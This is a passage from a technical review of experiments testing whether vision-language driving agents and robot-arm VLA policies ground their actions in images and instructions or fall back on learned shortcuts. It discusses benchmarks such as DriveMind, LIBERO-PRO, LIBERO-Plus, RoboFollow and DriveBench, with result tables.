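VAD and UniAD contain no language model. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, asked whether driving agents built on VLMs have the same weakness, and whether the reasoning they write before planning affects the plan. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples covering 61 types of scenario from nuPlan, a large collection of real drives. Each sample keeps the camera images separate from the text, which contains the car's current state, motion history and route. The target output is a passage of reasoning followed by the human driver's path.

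GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning from the images, the true positions of nearby objects and the path the human driver went on to take. It had to explain that path without revealing that the path was part of its input. People checked a random tenth of the results.

Song and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B several times, each time leaving out different parts of the samples. They tested every agent on 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. In the closed-loop tests, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the agent. Scores run from 0 to 100, and these are for a three-second horizon:

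| Agent | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent: images, text and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15 |
| Images and text, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55 |
| Text only, no images or reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45 |
| Full agent without motion history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09 |
| Full agent without history or current state | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27 |
| Full agent without any of the driving text | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58 |
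| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before fine-tuning | 31.50 | 36.99 | 9.87 |

The Qwen agent trained without images matched the full agent. The same was true with LLaVA-1.6, another VLM, where the agent without images scored 92.87 in closed loop and the full agent scored 91.32. Removing the driving text lowered the Qwen agent's score by 13 points. Song and colleagues conclude that agents plan from the text and make little use of the images or their own reasoning.

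The table alone does not establish that. Song and colleagues trained each agent separately, so the blind agent's score shows what an agent can achieve from text alone, and the full agent might reach the same score by using its cameras. The 13-point loss is also ambiguous. Images from a single moment reveal little about the car's speed and nothing about where it is supposed to go, so even an agent that used its images perfectly would lose points without the text. Extracting motion from video is also hard for current VLMs. In *EgoDyn-Bench* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model answered questions about a car's own motion with 59.6 percent accuracy from text and 38.9 percent from images.

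Not all driving VLAs depend so heavily on ego state. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) retrained a model without it, and the driving score fell by only 0.6 points from 86.8. Leaving out the navigation command made no significant difference.

### Attention, reinforcement learning and false motion data

Three further experiments on DriveMind examine how the trained agents behave. One measures attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. While an agent wrote its reasoning, 11.5 percent of its final-layer attention went to image tokens. When it then wrote the path, the image share fell to 1.8 percent, while the driving text received 27.0 percent and the reasoning 19.4 percent.

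These shares fit the claim that images matter little for planning, but they cannot prove it, because information from the images can reach the path indirectly, through reasoning tokens that drew on the images earlier. About 52 percent also went to other text, such as the general instructions and the parts of the path already written, so the driving text received less than half.

The researchers also tried a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The agent produced eight answers to each input, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Two rewards measured how closely the planned positions and speeds matched the human driver's, and a third checked that the answer had the required format. After this training, the full agent's closed-loop score fell from 92.38 to 91.74. When the researchers applied GRPO directly to the original Qwen model, the model scored 84.51 with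 the driving text and 55.44 without it.

Song and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens the shortcut. A simpler reading is that the rewards did not discourage it, because an answer that copies the car's recent motion earns the same reward as one that reaches the same path by examining the road. Song and colleagues also write that the agent trained without text performed well below the original model. Its open-loop score and collision rate were much worse, but its closed-loop score was 18 points higher.

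The most direct evidence comes from feeding trained agents false motion data while leaving the images unchanged. One test added a sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed. This moved the end of the planned path sideways by about 8.7 metres for the agent trained with GRPO and about 7.6 metres for an agent trained with Omnidrive, a method meant to reduce dependence on motion data. At 10 metres per second, the false sideways speed would shift the car by only 3 metres in three seconds, so the agents seem to have amplified the error. But cars rarely slide sideways at a tenth of their forward speed, so the false input was also unusual.

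In the other version, the researchers mirrored the motion history, so that a car that had merged from the left appeared to have merged from the right. Both agents consistently planned the manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The agent trained with GRPO often still used the images to argue correctly for turning left, then planned a path to the right. In those cases its reasoning evidently reflected what the scene required, but the false history still determined the path. This is an ego-state prior overriding an observation, and it is much stronger evidence of this than the blind agent's score.

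### Removing the image from Impromptu-VLA

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) altered the input images of a trained model without retraining it. They used the 3-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA, which receives one front-camera image and a text prompt with the car's state and its last three seconds of motion. They ran open-loop tests on nuScenes and closed-loop tests in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages dangerous situations, such as a stationary car in the vehicle's path, and scores safer driving higher. They ran each scenario 30 times and counted leaving the road as a failure.

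| Change to the image | Open-loop error (m) | Safety score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6 |
| Random noise in its place | 0.323 | 1.471 | 73.7 |
| Image removed | 0.333 | 1.328 | 79.3 |
| Resolution reduced by 90% | 0.319 | 1.066 | 85.0 |
| Position codes of image tokens shuffled | 0.317 | 1.310 | 81.4 |
| Large blocks of image tokens shuffled | 0.325 | 1.680 | 73.1 |

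Removing the image raised the open-loop error by 7.1 percent, or about two centimetres, and lowered the closed-loop safety score by 14.6 percent. He et al. conclude that interactive driving depends more on vision than open-loop scores suggest.

The direction of the result is plausible, but the model collided in 76.6 percent of cases even with its camera working normally, so removing the image could not add many collisions. Vision evidently affected some of its decisions. In one run, the model slowed down for a stationary car ahead when it had the image but did not react to the car without it.

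The other rows make it hard to treat the drop in score as a measure of how much the model relies on vision. A very blurred image contains more information than no image at all, yet it produced a worse safety score. Shuffling large blocks of image tokens scrambled the scene's layout but improved the score by 8 percent. He and colleagues suggest that the model processed the scrambled scene as more complex and so drove more cautiously. With random noise, collisions became slightly rarer, but the car left the road in 5.4 percent of runs instead of 1.5 percent. Unfamiliar images therefore affected the model's driving in ways beyond removing information. The study also covers only one model.

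### Why open-loop and closed-loop results differ

In an open-loop test, the recorded history already contains the human driver's reactions. Each new prediction also starts from the human's position, so a blind model's errors cannot build up.

In a closed-loop test, the motion history comes from the model's own driving, so it contains no sign of an obstacle until the model reacts to it. NeuroNCAP makes the test even harder for a blind model by adding obstacles that were absent from the original drive, so no human braked for them.

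Closed-loop testing alone is not enough to expose a blind agent, since DriveMind's matched the full agent there as well. Its test scenarios came from ordinary recorded traffic, and a car that just keeps going has little time to hit anything in three seconds. The choice of scenarios seems to matter at least as much as whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop evaluation on similar grounds, arguing that the real problem lies in the test data and metrics. The curb measure supports that argument, since it exposed a blind planner's weakness without simulation.

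Policies for robot arms show the same gap between recorded and live performance. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) tested a small policy without readings of the arm's position. On recorded demonstrations, its errors were 0.93 to 1.03 times those of the full policy. When it controlled the arm, its success rate on LIBERO's Object suite was 18.2 percent, compared with 99.6 percent for the full policy.

The researchers then restored the simulator to moments just before the failed grasps and let each policy continue from there. The full policy succeeded in 94.4 percent of these attempts and the reduced policy in 5.6 percent. The situations were therefore recoverable, but the reduced policy could rarely recover from positions missing from the demonstrations.

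### Robot arms without instructions or images

In manipulation, the instruction is the input that models can most easily do without. In three experiments, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA based on a 4-billion-parameter VLM on images alone. In the first, the policy succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials across 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, compared with 47.8 percent for the version with instructions. The test scenes and tasks closely resembled the training data, so the scene usually indicated what to do.

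Their second experiment was the LIBERO test in which success collapsed only on the Goal suite, whose tasks share one scene. *DeRail* later ran finished policies on the same suites with the instruction "remain still", and counted a trial as successful if the robot completed the original task. The success rates, in percent, follow the same broad pattern:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
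|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B VLA, trained with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| 4B VLA, trained without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, told "remain still" | 58.4 | 96.2 | 77.4 | 9.2 |
| π0.5, told "remain still" | 67.4 | 66.6 | 75.6 | 12.8 |
| π0, told "remain still" | 26.2 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

On most suites, the finished policies scored lower when told to "remain still" than the policy trained without instructions, so they had not learned to ignore language completely. But a robot that obeyed the instruction would have scored zero on every suite. OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task in 60.3 percent of all trials, and in each of those trials a scene shortcut overrode the instruction.

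Success rates understate how often the robot ignores the instruction. On the Object suite, *DeRail* found many trials in which the robot was told to stay still but carried out a different task from the original one, and these trials counted as failures.

In their third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions on two large collections of real-robot data and tested it in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training images. The policy fitted the training data fairly well but succeeded in almost none of the trials. A policy built on the same framework with instructions succeeded in 55.2 percent, so the change of appearance alone does not explain the failure. Lian and colleagues argue that the policy without instructions had learned to recognise tasks from details such as lighting and background, which the simulator does not reproduce. The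 policy may also have been unable to tell which of several possible tasks the test required.

In robot manipulation, removing the images has the opposite effect to that in driving. *DeRail* tested five policies with every camera view replaced by a single uniform colour, and none averaged more than 1.9 percent success across the LIBERO suites. The few successes were mostly accidental. For example, two policies kept moving towards the stove while rotating the gripper, and sometimes turned the knob.

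Part of the difference between the fields comes from their tasks. A car's speed and route largely determine where it will be in three seconds, whereas a robot arm has to reach an object with centimetre accuracy. But objects in LIBERO hardly change position between trials, so a policy could in principle reach many of them from memory. The policies instead moved erratically or repetitively, which suggests that the blank image disrupted them as well as hiding the objects. The near-zero scores therefore do not prove that these policies normally use the image to locate what they pick up.

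"Remain still" was also an unfamiliar input, because the policies had never trained on it. *DeRail* therefore fine-tuned a policy on that instruction and then issued it in the middle of a task. The policy still often failed to stop. If the gripper was already close to an object, it tended to keep moving towards it and complete the grasp.

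## Moving objects and changing instructions in robot manipulation

In counterfactual scene tests, researchers change one fact in the scene or the request, hold the rest fixed and check whether the robot's action changes as it should. The altered inputs are much less unfamiliar to the model than a blank image or an empty instruction. If the arm goes to the wrong place, that place is evidence of which prior influenced the action.

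### The case of the moved bottle

Suppose engineers fine-tune a model that controls a robot arm, using demonstrations from several tables with one task per table. At the first table, the instruction is always "pick up the bottle", and the bottle is always on the left. At another, the instruction is always "pick up the butter", and the butter is always on the right. The first table also has butter at the back, but no demonstration there involves it.

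Researchers can move the bottle to the front, put a carton in its old place and give the usual instruction. Alternatively, they can leave the bottle table as it was and ask for the butter. The arm's destination then depends on what drives it:

| Test at the bottle table | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut | Visual grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle moved to the front, "pick up the bottle" | Left | Left | Front |
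| Nothing moved, "pick up the butter" | Left | Right | Back |

Moving the bottle cannot separate the two shortcuts, because the arm has always gone left both at this table and after the word "bottle". Asking for the butter gives three different destinations, but only because the butter's training place differs from both its current place and the bottle's place. If the butter had been on the left in its own demonstrations, a robot that grasped the bottle could be following either shortcut.

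*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nuisance changes, after which the familiar movement is still correct, from counterfactual changes, which require a different movement. Nuisance changes do not test grounding, because a policy that ignores words will still succeed when researchers reword "pick up the bottle".

### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Two benchmarks released in October 2025 modified the LIBERO tasks, on which many VLAs had near-perfect scores. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the objects' appearance and starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. They ran 50 trials per task with OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5. Success rates that had exceeded 90 percent fell to zero in several of the changed versions. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded after objects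 changed position, while π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent of trials.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues also describe individual cases. A robot told to pick up the salad dressing grasped a can of alphabet soup that stood in its place, and it reached for the same spot when nothing was there. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". They conclude that the models had memorised movements. The nonsense instruction is weak evidence of this, because no movement would have been correct and the demonstrations contain no example of declining a request.

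Chen and colleagues later corrected the way LIBERO-PRO delivers instructions to the policies, so their figures are probably more reliable wherever the instruction changes. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia. Success rates in percent were:

| Policy and change | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, objects swapped | 46.6 | 18.2 | 34.2 | 9.4 |
| π0.5, different task requested | 53.0 | 11.0 | 21.2 | 17.0 |
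| GR00T N1.7, objects swapped | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, different task requested | 51.4 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |

Each of these rates is at least 42 points below the same policy's score on the original tasks. Within each suite, both policies scored higher after every nuisance change than after either counterfactual change.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change: camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, wording, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. Four of the models scored as follows, in percent:

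| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm's start changed | Instruction reworded | Layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 |

The largest drops in performance came after a change in camera angle or starting pose, but they are the least informative about priors because an ordinary lack of robustness could explain them. The layout results are more informative. Adding unrelated objects to the table barely affected five of the ten models, whereas moving the target caused large drops. But this is the same kind of test as the moved bottle, so it doesn't show which shortcut was responsible.

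Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest effect. To find out why, Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT with no instruction. They report that success hardly changed on the Object suite and fell markedly only on the Long suite. Fang and colleagues found a different pattern in the same model, which succeeded 85.0 percent of the time on Long and 10.0 percent on Goal. Their result is consistent with that of Lian and colleagues, who found that success on Goal collapsed in a policy trained without instructions. When Fei and colleagues instead asked for another object in the scene, such as tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero and the arms tended to carry out the original task.

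Newer models have higher totals on LIBERO-Plus. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 at 84.6 percent and OpenVLA-OFT at 71.4 percent. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent for a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. These totals are averages that include changes in lighting, noise and other conditions that don't alter the task. *ΔWAM* says its policy has not solved large rearrangements of the scene.

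### LIBERO-CF and the pull of the usual object

LIBERO-CF, the benchmark that Fang and colleagues built, leaves LIBERO's layouts alone and requests something else that is possible in them. Its 50 tasks cover objects that had been mere background, objects from other tasks, longer sequences, and objects absent from fine-tuning. The researchers scored contact with the requested object separately from completion of the task, and they recorded how often the robot did the scene's usual task instead. The averages, in percent, were:

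| Model | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched usual object | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

Removing the usual object from one suite's scenes raised contact with the requested object from 39.0 to 64.4 percent, averaged over the three models, and doubled task success to 40.0 percent. So in many of the failed trials, the policies could probably have followed the instruction, but the arm went toward the familiar object instead.

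The same team tested π0.5 on a real Franka arm. For each scene, they fine-tuned it on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two alternatives, then ran ten trials per instruction. With three identical white cups and the middle one as the usual target, the arm touched the left cup in two of the ten trials where it was told to, and the right cup in three of ten. It did better with distinctive-looking objects, even without any demonstration, picking up a Rubik's cube in five of ten trials and a basketball in six. In four of the five failures with the cube, the robot still performed a familiar behaviour instead of the requested one.

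### Instructions that contradict the scene

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, extended the idea with ICBench, whose instructions are impossible to carry out. They changed the instructions for 30 LIBERO tasks in four ways: a wrong attribute for the object ("pick up the white bowl" when the only bowl is black), a wrong attribute for the destination, both, or an impossible spatial relation, such as putting a block under the table. The scenes stayed the same, and success still meant completing the original task. A high score is therefore a bad result, because a policy that took account of the whole instruction should not have completed that task.

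π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 76.4 to 99.8 percent of the time under these instructions, compared with 95.8 to 98.8 percent under the normal ones. π0 was the most sensitive and scored lowest on Goal tasks with an impossible spatial relation. On a real arm, π0 frequently placed a blue cube in a drawer even though the instruction did not fit the scene.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call this linguistic blindness, but that term is too broad for the Goal results. OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.2 percent of the original Goal tasks when the instruction gave the destination a wrong attribute, but only 10.0 percent when Fang and colleagues gave it no instruction. It must have used the words to choose among the ten tasks, even though the false adjective made no difference. The policy seems to match an instruction to the most similar one from its training. This is a weakness, but not always the wrong response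 in this test, since a person asked for the white bowl might also hand over the only bowl on the table, whatever its color.

### Training scenes that need the instruction

In LIBERO, the scene often identifies the task during training. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built *RoboFollow*, a benchmark in which it does not. They measure scene entropy, which is close to the quantity H(l | v) in the information bound, but they compute it for the start of an episode instead of every frame. RoboFollow has 75 training tasks in only six scene configurations, which gives 3.78 bits. The four LIBERO suites together have 0.88 bits. Nearly all of that comes from the Goal suite, whose ten tasks make up a quarter of the total and contribute ¼ × log₂ 10 ≈ 0.83 bits.

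The researchers tested nine fine-tuned policies at four levels. L0 repeats the training conditions. L1 keeps the instruction but rearranges the objects, L2 keeps the layout but recombines familiar words in the instruction, and L3 makes both changes. An intent score records whether the robot attempts the right action at each stage, even if the grasp fails.

In one family of scenes, the instructions use phrases such as "to the left of" to identify one of several similar or identical objects. π0's intent score in these scenes fell from 98.2 percent at L0 to 0.0 at L1, and π0.5's fell from 99.1 to 45.5. Five other policies, including GR00T N1.6, also scored zero at L1. Poor motor control cannot explain a zero on this measure. A pure scene shortcut is also unlikely, because π0.5 scored only 16.0 percent at L0 with an empty instruction. It needed the words to do the trained tasks, but after the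 swap the same words often led it to the wrong object, as expected from an instruction shortcut.

The effect of a swap depends on how the instruction identifies the object. When the instruction used colour, size or shape, π0's score fell only from 95.6 percent at L0 to 77.5 percent at L1, and π0.5's fell from 100 to 77.5 percent. These policies can find some moved objects, but they have much more trouble when the instruction relies on relations between lookalikes.

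Some of the errors may be perception failures. The VLM inside the fine-tuned π0.5 correctly answered only 3 of 20 questions about the scenes with coloured objects, although training on actions may also have damaged its ability to answer in words. But better perception did not solve the problem. Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer VLM, answered 19 of the 20 correctly, yet a policy built on it had an intent score of 6.3 percent at L1 in the same scenes.

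### Which policies follow the scene and which the instruction

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran both halves of the bottle example on six VLAs. They used five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they left the scene alone and gave the training instruction for a different object in it, choosing pairs for which the three predicted destinations differ. The counts were:

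| Policy | Trials per test | Object moved: closed at its old place | Object moved: reached it | New request: closed at the scene's usual place | New request: closed at the requested object's training place | New request: reached the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
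| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

Five of the policies seem to behave identically when the object is moved, but they differ when the instruction requests a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA go where the arm usually goes in that scene, while the π policies go where the requested object stood in its own demonstrations, even though something else is there now. Almost none of the policies reach the requested object.

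π0.5 is the partial exception, since it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. In 14 of these, the object happened to stand on a spot that served as the training place in other tasks, so a shortcut could have led there too. Without them the count is 28 (the paper's main text gives 29). The policy evidently locates the object at least some of the time, and masking parts of its attention changes how often it does.

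### Following small shifts and missing large ones

Vision still guides these policies over short distances, so they do more than replay memorised coordinates. Zhang, Li and colleagues moved three objects in the Goal suite to new positions and left the old places empty. π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55 percent of those that had moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24 percent of those that had moved farther. π0 reached 42.5 percent of the targets that had moved less than 20 centimetres and none of the others.

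How far objects move helps explain why benchmarks give different results for the same model. π0.5 succeeded in 85.8 percent of trials in the layout category of LIBERO-Plus, but averaged 31.7 percent across three suites on the position swaps of LIBERO-PRO. Layout changes in LIBERO-Plus include added objects and shifts that preserve the target's relation to its neighbours, whereas a swap also puts a different object in the target's old place.

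Trials by Chen and colleagues separate the choice of target from the movement towards it. When they shifted an object by 10 centimetres, π0.5 followed it. When they swapped two objects, it often still went to the target's original position. In nine trials they combined the swap and the shift, so that the wrong object stood slightly away from that position. In all nine, the arm adjusted its path to track the wrong object. The policy was using its camera to guide the hand, but not to choose which object to pick up.

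Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, asked whether policies also adjust how they lift. In 23 LIBERO tasks, Xu made containers heavier (the milk carton, for example, went from 32 to 309 grams) and signalled the change either in words ("the full carton of milk") or by showing coffee or soup inside an open mug or bowl. For each of six VLAs, Xu compared the first ten movement commands after the grasp with those for the original object, then divided the difference by the policy's normal variation between runs. The ratio is about 1 if the policy has not changed how it lifts.

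Most ratios for the vertical movement were between 0.97 and 1.07. SmolVLA's ratio was 1.38 when the instruction called the container full, but it was 1.40 when Xu merely reworded the object's name, so the wording was responsible. When the contents were visible, π0-FAST (1.33) and VLA-JEPA (1.15) lifted the heavier object faster, while people lift heavy things more slowly. Success fell for every policy. With the verbal cue, rewording alone accounted for most of the loss.

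These results suggest that the policies replay a learned lifting motion rather than adapt it. But LIBERO sets an object's mass by its size alone, so the fine-tuning data does not link a full mug to a heavier load. The policies could only have learned that link in earlier training. Xu's experiment therefore shows that the policies do not apply general knowledge about weight when moving the arm, which is a weaker finding than a policy overriding evidence it had learned to use.

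### Whether vision overrides language or the reverse

Fang and colleagues report vision overriding language, while *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports instructions overriding visual grounding. Much of this apparent contradiction disappears when the results are sorted by model, training data and test.

Policies differ in how much they depend on instructions. In the vision-only runs by Fang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT kept an average success rate of 69.1 percent, π0.5 kept 51.7 percent and π0 only 18.5 percent. The order was the same when a new instruction conflicted with the scene: OpenVLA-OFT went to the scene's usual place in every trial, π0.5 in 18 percent of trials and π0 in none. "Vision overrides language" is therefore a fair description of OpenVLA-OFT, but mostly not of π0.

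Training data may explain part of this difference. The standard OpenVLA-OFT checkpoints appear to be trained on one LIBERO suite each, and in most suites the scene is enough to identify the task. A single π0 or π0.5 checkpoint is trained on all four suites, including Goal, where a policy has to use the instruction. A policy also has to use the instruction in nearly all of RoboFollow's training scenes, and the failures on RoboFollow look like instruction shortcuts. No experiment has isolated the effect of training data, and the models also differ in architecture and pretraining.

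The results also depend on the test. LIBERO-CF found that π0.5 touched the usual object in 68.8 percent of its Object trials, compared with 18 percent in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. In LIBERO's Object demonstrations, the requested object always stood at one of two fixed positions. If the newly requested object was trained at the position where the scene's usual object now stands, a robot that uses the instruction as a shortcut to that position will also touch the usual object. LIBERO-CF would record that as following the scene. Some of its tasks also request background objects that were never requested in the demonstrations, so the model has no trained position to associate with their names and may fall back on what it usually does in that scene.

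Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that one policy can fail in both ways. They labelled 381 runs of π0.5 under altered conditions and found that 52 percent repeated the scene's original task and 15 percent performed another task from training. Counting a few hybrids, 69 percent followed familiar behaviour, 27 percent roughly met the new requirement and only 4 percent were incoherent. On Goal the policy often switched to another trained task, while on Long it usually stayed with the original. For GR00T N1.7, 73 percent of runs followed familiar behaviour. Such systematic errors are hard to attribute to a general loss of robustness.

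Policies tend to follow the scene rather than the instruction when the scene predicted the task during training or when the instruction is unfamiliar. Policies that had to learn to tell instructions apart tend to follow an instruction they recognise. In either case, the arm goes to a place from the demonstrations, and the object's current position has too little influence on where it moves.

### Few demonstrations, simulation and measures of success

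All the policies in these comparisons had been fine-tuned on narrow sets of demonstrations, so the failures may come more from the fine-tuning data than from VLAs themselves. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind does not help much. When Chen and colleagues increased the LIBERO demonstrations from a quarter of the set to the full set, success after swaps or changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below the original score. In RoboFollow's scenes with coloured objects, doubling the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50 raised π0.5's intent score at every level but left the gap between L0 and L2 at about 55 points. This fits the earlier prediction that repeating a pairing of scene and instruction does not teach a policy to separate them.

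A few examples of the right kind can matter more. Fang and colleagues tested π0.5 on four alternative tasks with the real Franka arm. It succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each and 22 with two. Chen and colleagues gave a real UR5e arm 400 demonstrations in a single layout, and it succeeded in all 40 trials with familiar positions but only 3 of 40 with new ones. When they spread the same number of demonstrations over four layouts, it succeeded in 30 of 40 trials with new positions.

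These real-robot results are also some evidence that the effect is not an artefact of simulation. They agree in direction with the simulated results, although each rests on a few dozen trials. In a further pilot with π0.5 in *RoboFollow*, success fell from 20 of 40 on trained instructions to 6 of 40 on new ones. This drop is harder to interpret because the new instructions also required different combinations of picking and stacking.

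Task success alone can hide where a policy went wrong. After position swaps in the Spatial suite, SmolVLA's gripper first closed on the correct object in 88.8 percent of trials, yet it never completed the task. The first grasp alone can also mislead, because a robot may grasp the wrong object and then recover. For objects moved 20 to 30 centimetres, π0.5's success rate of 57.5 percent was slightly higher than its rate of first reaching the target. Contact, first grasp and completion are best reported together, along with what the robot did instead of the correct action.

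GR00T N1.7 and TurboVLA, both from 2026, did no better than π0.5 in tests of this kind, and GR00T N1.7 almost never succeeded after a swap. Guo, Xie and colleagues note that π0.7, a later π model, reportedly follows instructions better after training on more diverse data with richer context, but none of the studies described here tested it on moved objects or competing requests.

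## Question-answering tests of driving models

Researchers can't safely rearrange cars on a real road the way they can swap objects on a table, so many studies of driving models ask the model about recorded scenes instead of testing how it drives. *DrivingBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents in a real Toyota Corolla, notes that earlier driving tests of language models mostly took this form or ran in a simulator. Question-answering tests are easy to build because driving datasets already label the vehicles, pedestrians and weather in each image. Researchers can also use them to check a common argument for using VLMs in cars, that a system which explains its decisions in words is easier to trust.

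### What an answer says about control

Questions about a picture usually leave out the car's recent motion, so they mainly test whether a language prior overrides the image, not whether the ego-state prior does. A correct answer may also have no effect on the steering. Song and colleagues' agent, for example, produced correct reasoning for turning left but then planned a path to the right.

A wrong answer is ambiguous because the model may have missed the object, misread the question or followed a prior. Training a model to drive can also make it worse at answering questions. In *CausalDriveBench*, driving VLAs scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about cause and effect than general VLMs with the same backbones. Accuracy on these questions was uncorrelated with the accuracy of planned trajectories across the models tested, but with at most 13 models, a moderate correlation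 could easily have gone undetected.

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) found that models that did better at answering questions also tended to drive better. Fifteen open VLMs answered 14,000 questions and then drove through 100 simulated scenarios. The rank correlation between question-answering and driving performance was 0.664 for questions about a single image, 0.596 for questions that combine several views, moments or objects, and 0.418 for questions about what happens next. With only 15 models, the last figure could easily be due to chance.

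The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the types of question where it was weakest, without any driving examples. Its driving score rose from 0.90 to 8.02, compared with 12.62 for the best of the 15 models. Training on any one of three quite different groups of questions also raised the score, to between 4.6 and 5.2. These similar gains suggest that part of the benefit was general, perhaps from more reliable output in the required format. A model's answers are therefore some evidence of its driving ability, at least when a VLM controls the car directly, but they don't show which inputs a driving VLA uses to plan.

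### DriveBench and the black images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether VLMs base their answers about driving on what the camera shows. Their benchmark, DriveBench, uses 200 moments from DriveLM, a question-answering dataset about nuScenes scenes. They tested 12 VLMs in 17 settings: normal images, 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, motion blur and camera failure, and a text-only condition with completely black images. Of the 20,498 question-answer pairs, 1,261 use normal images and the rest use corrupted ones.

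Some of the multiple-choice questions ask how another road user is moving, with three options. Others ask what the car itself will do next, with four. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Other road user, normal image | Other road user, black image | Own car, normal image | Own car, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
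| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |

Four of the seven models answered questions about other road users about as well without the image as with it, while the other three scored at least 20 points lower without it. The results for the car's own behaviour are less informative because, even with the image, most models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. People scored 93.3 percent on questions about other road users and 69.5 percent on questions about the car's own behaviour.

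Unbalanced answers help explain why the image mattered so little. In DriveLM, 78.6 percent of the answers about the car's own movement were "going ahead", so a model that always chose it would seem competent. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the questions, but apparently not completely. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" for other road users whatever the image showed, and its 13-billion-parameter version scored 50.0 percent, so about half of the correct answers must still have been "going ahead". The best model scored only ten points higher than always answering "going ahead" would.

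The wording of the questions also contained clues to the answers. For example, a question might be about the object at position (480, 520) in the front camera, and an object near the centre of that view is probably a vehicle driving ahead. When Qwen2-VL-7B was given no images, its answers varied with the camera and coordinates named in the question.

*DriveAction* (2025) found a similar problem in a test of driving decisions. GPT-4o chose the right action 88.8 percent of the time with images and supporting text, and 81.0 percent of the time with neither. Removing the images lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points on average across the models.

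For open-ended questions, DriveBench used GPT-3.5 as a judge, scoring each answer out of 100. GPT-4o's answers about what the car should do averaged 75.8 with normal images and 73.2 with black ones. Xie and colleagues describe scores in the two conditions as closely aligned, but Qwen2-VL-72B's score fell from 49.4 to 5.6 on questions about the future movement of other objects.

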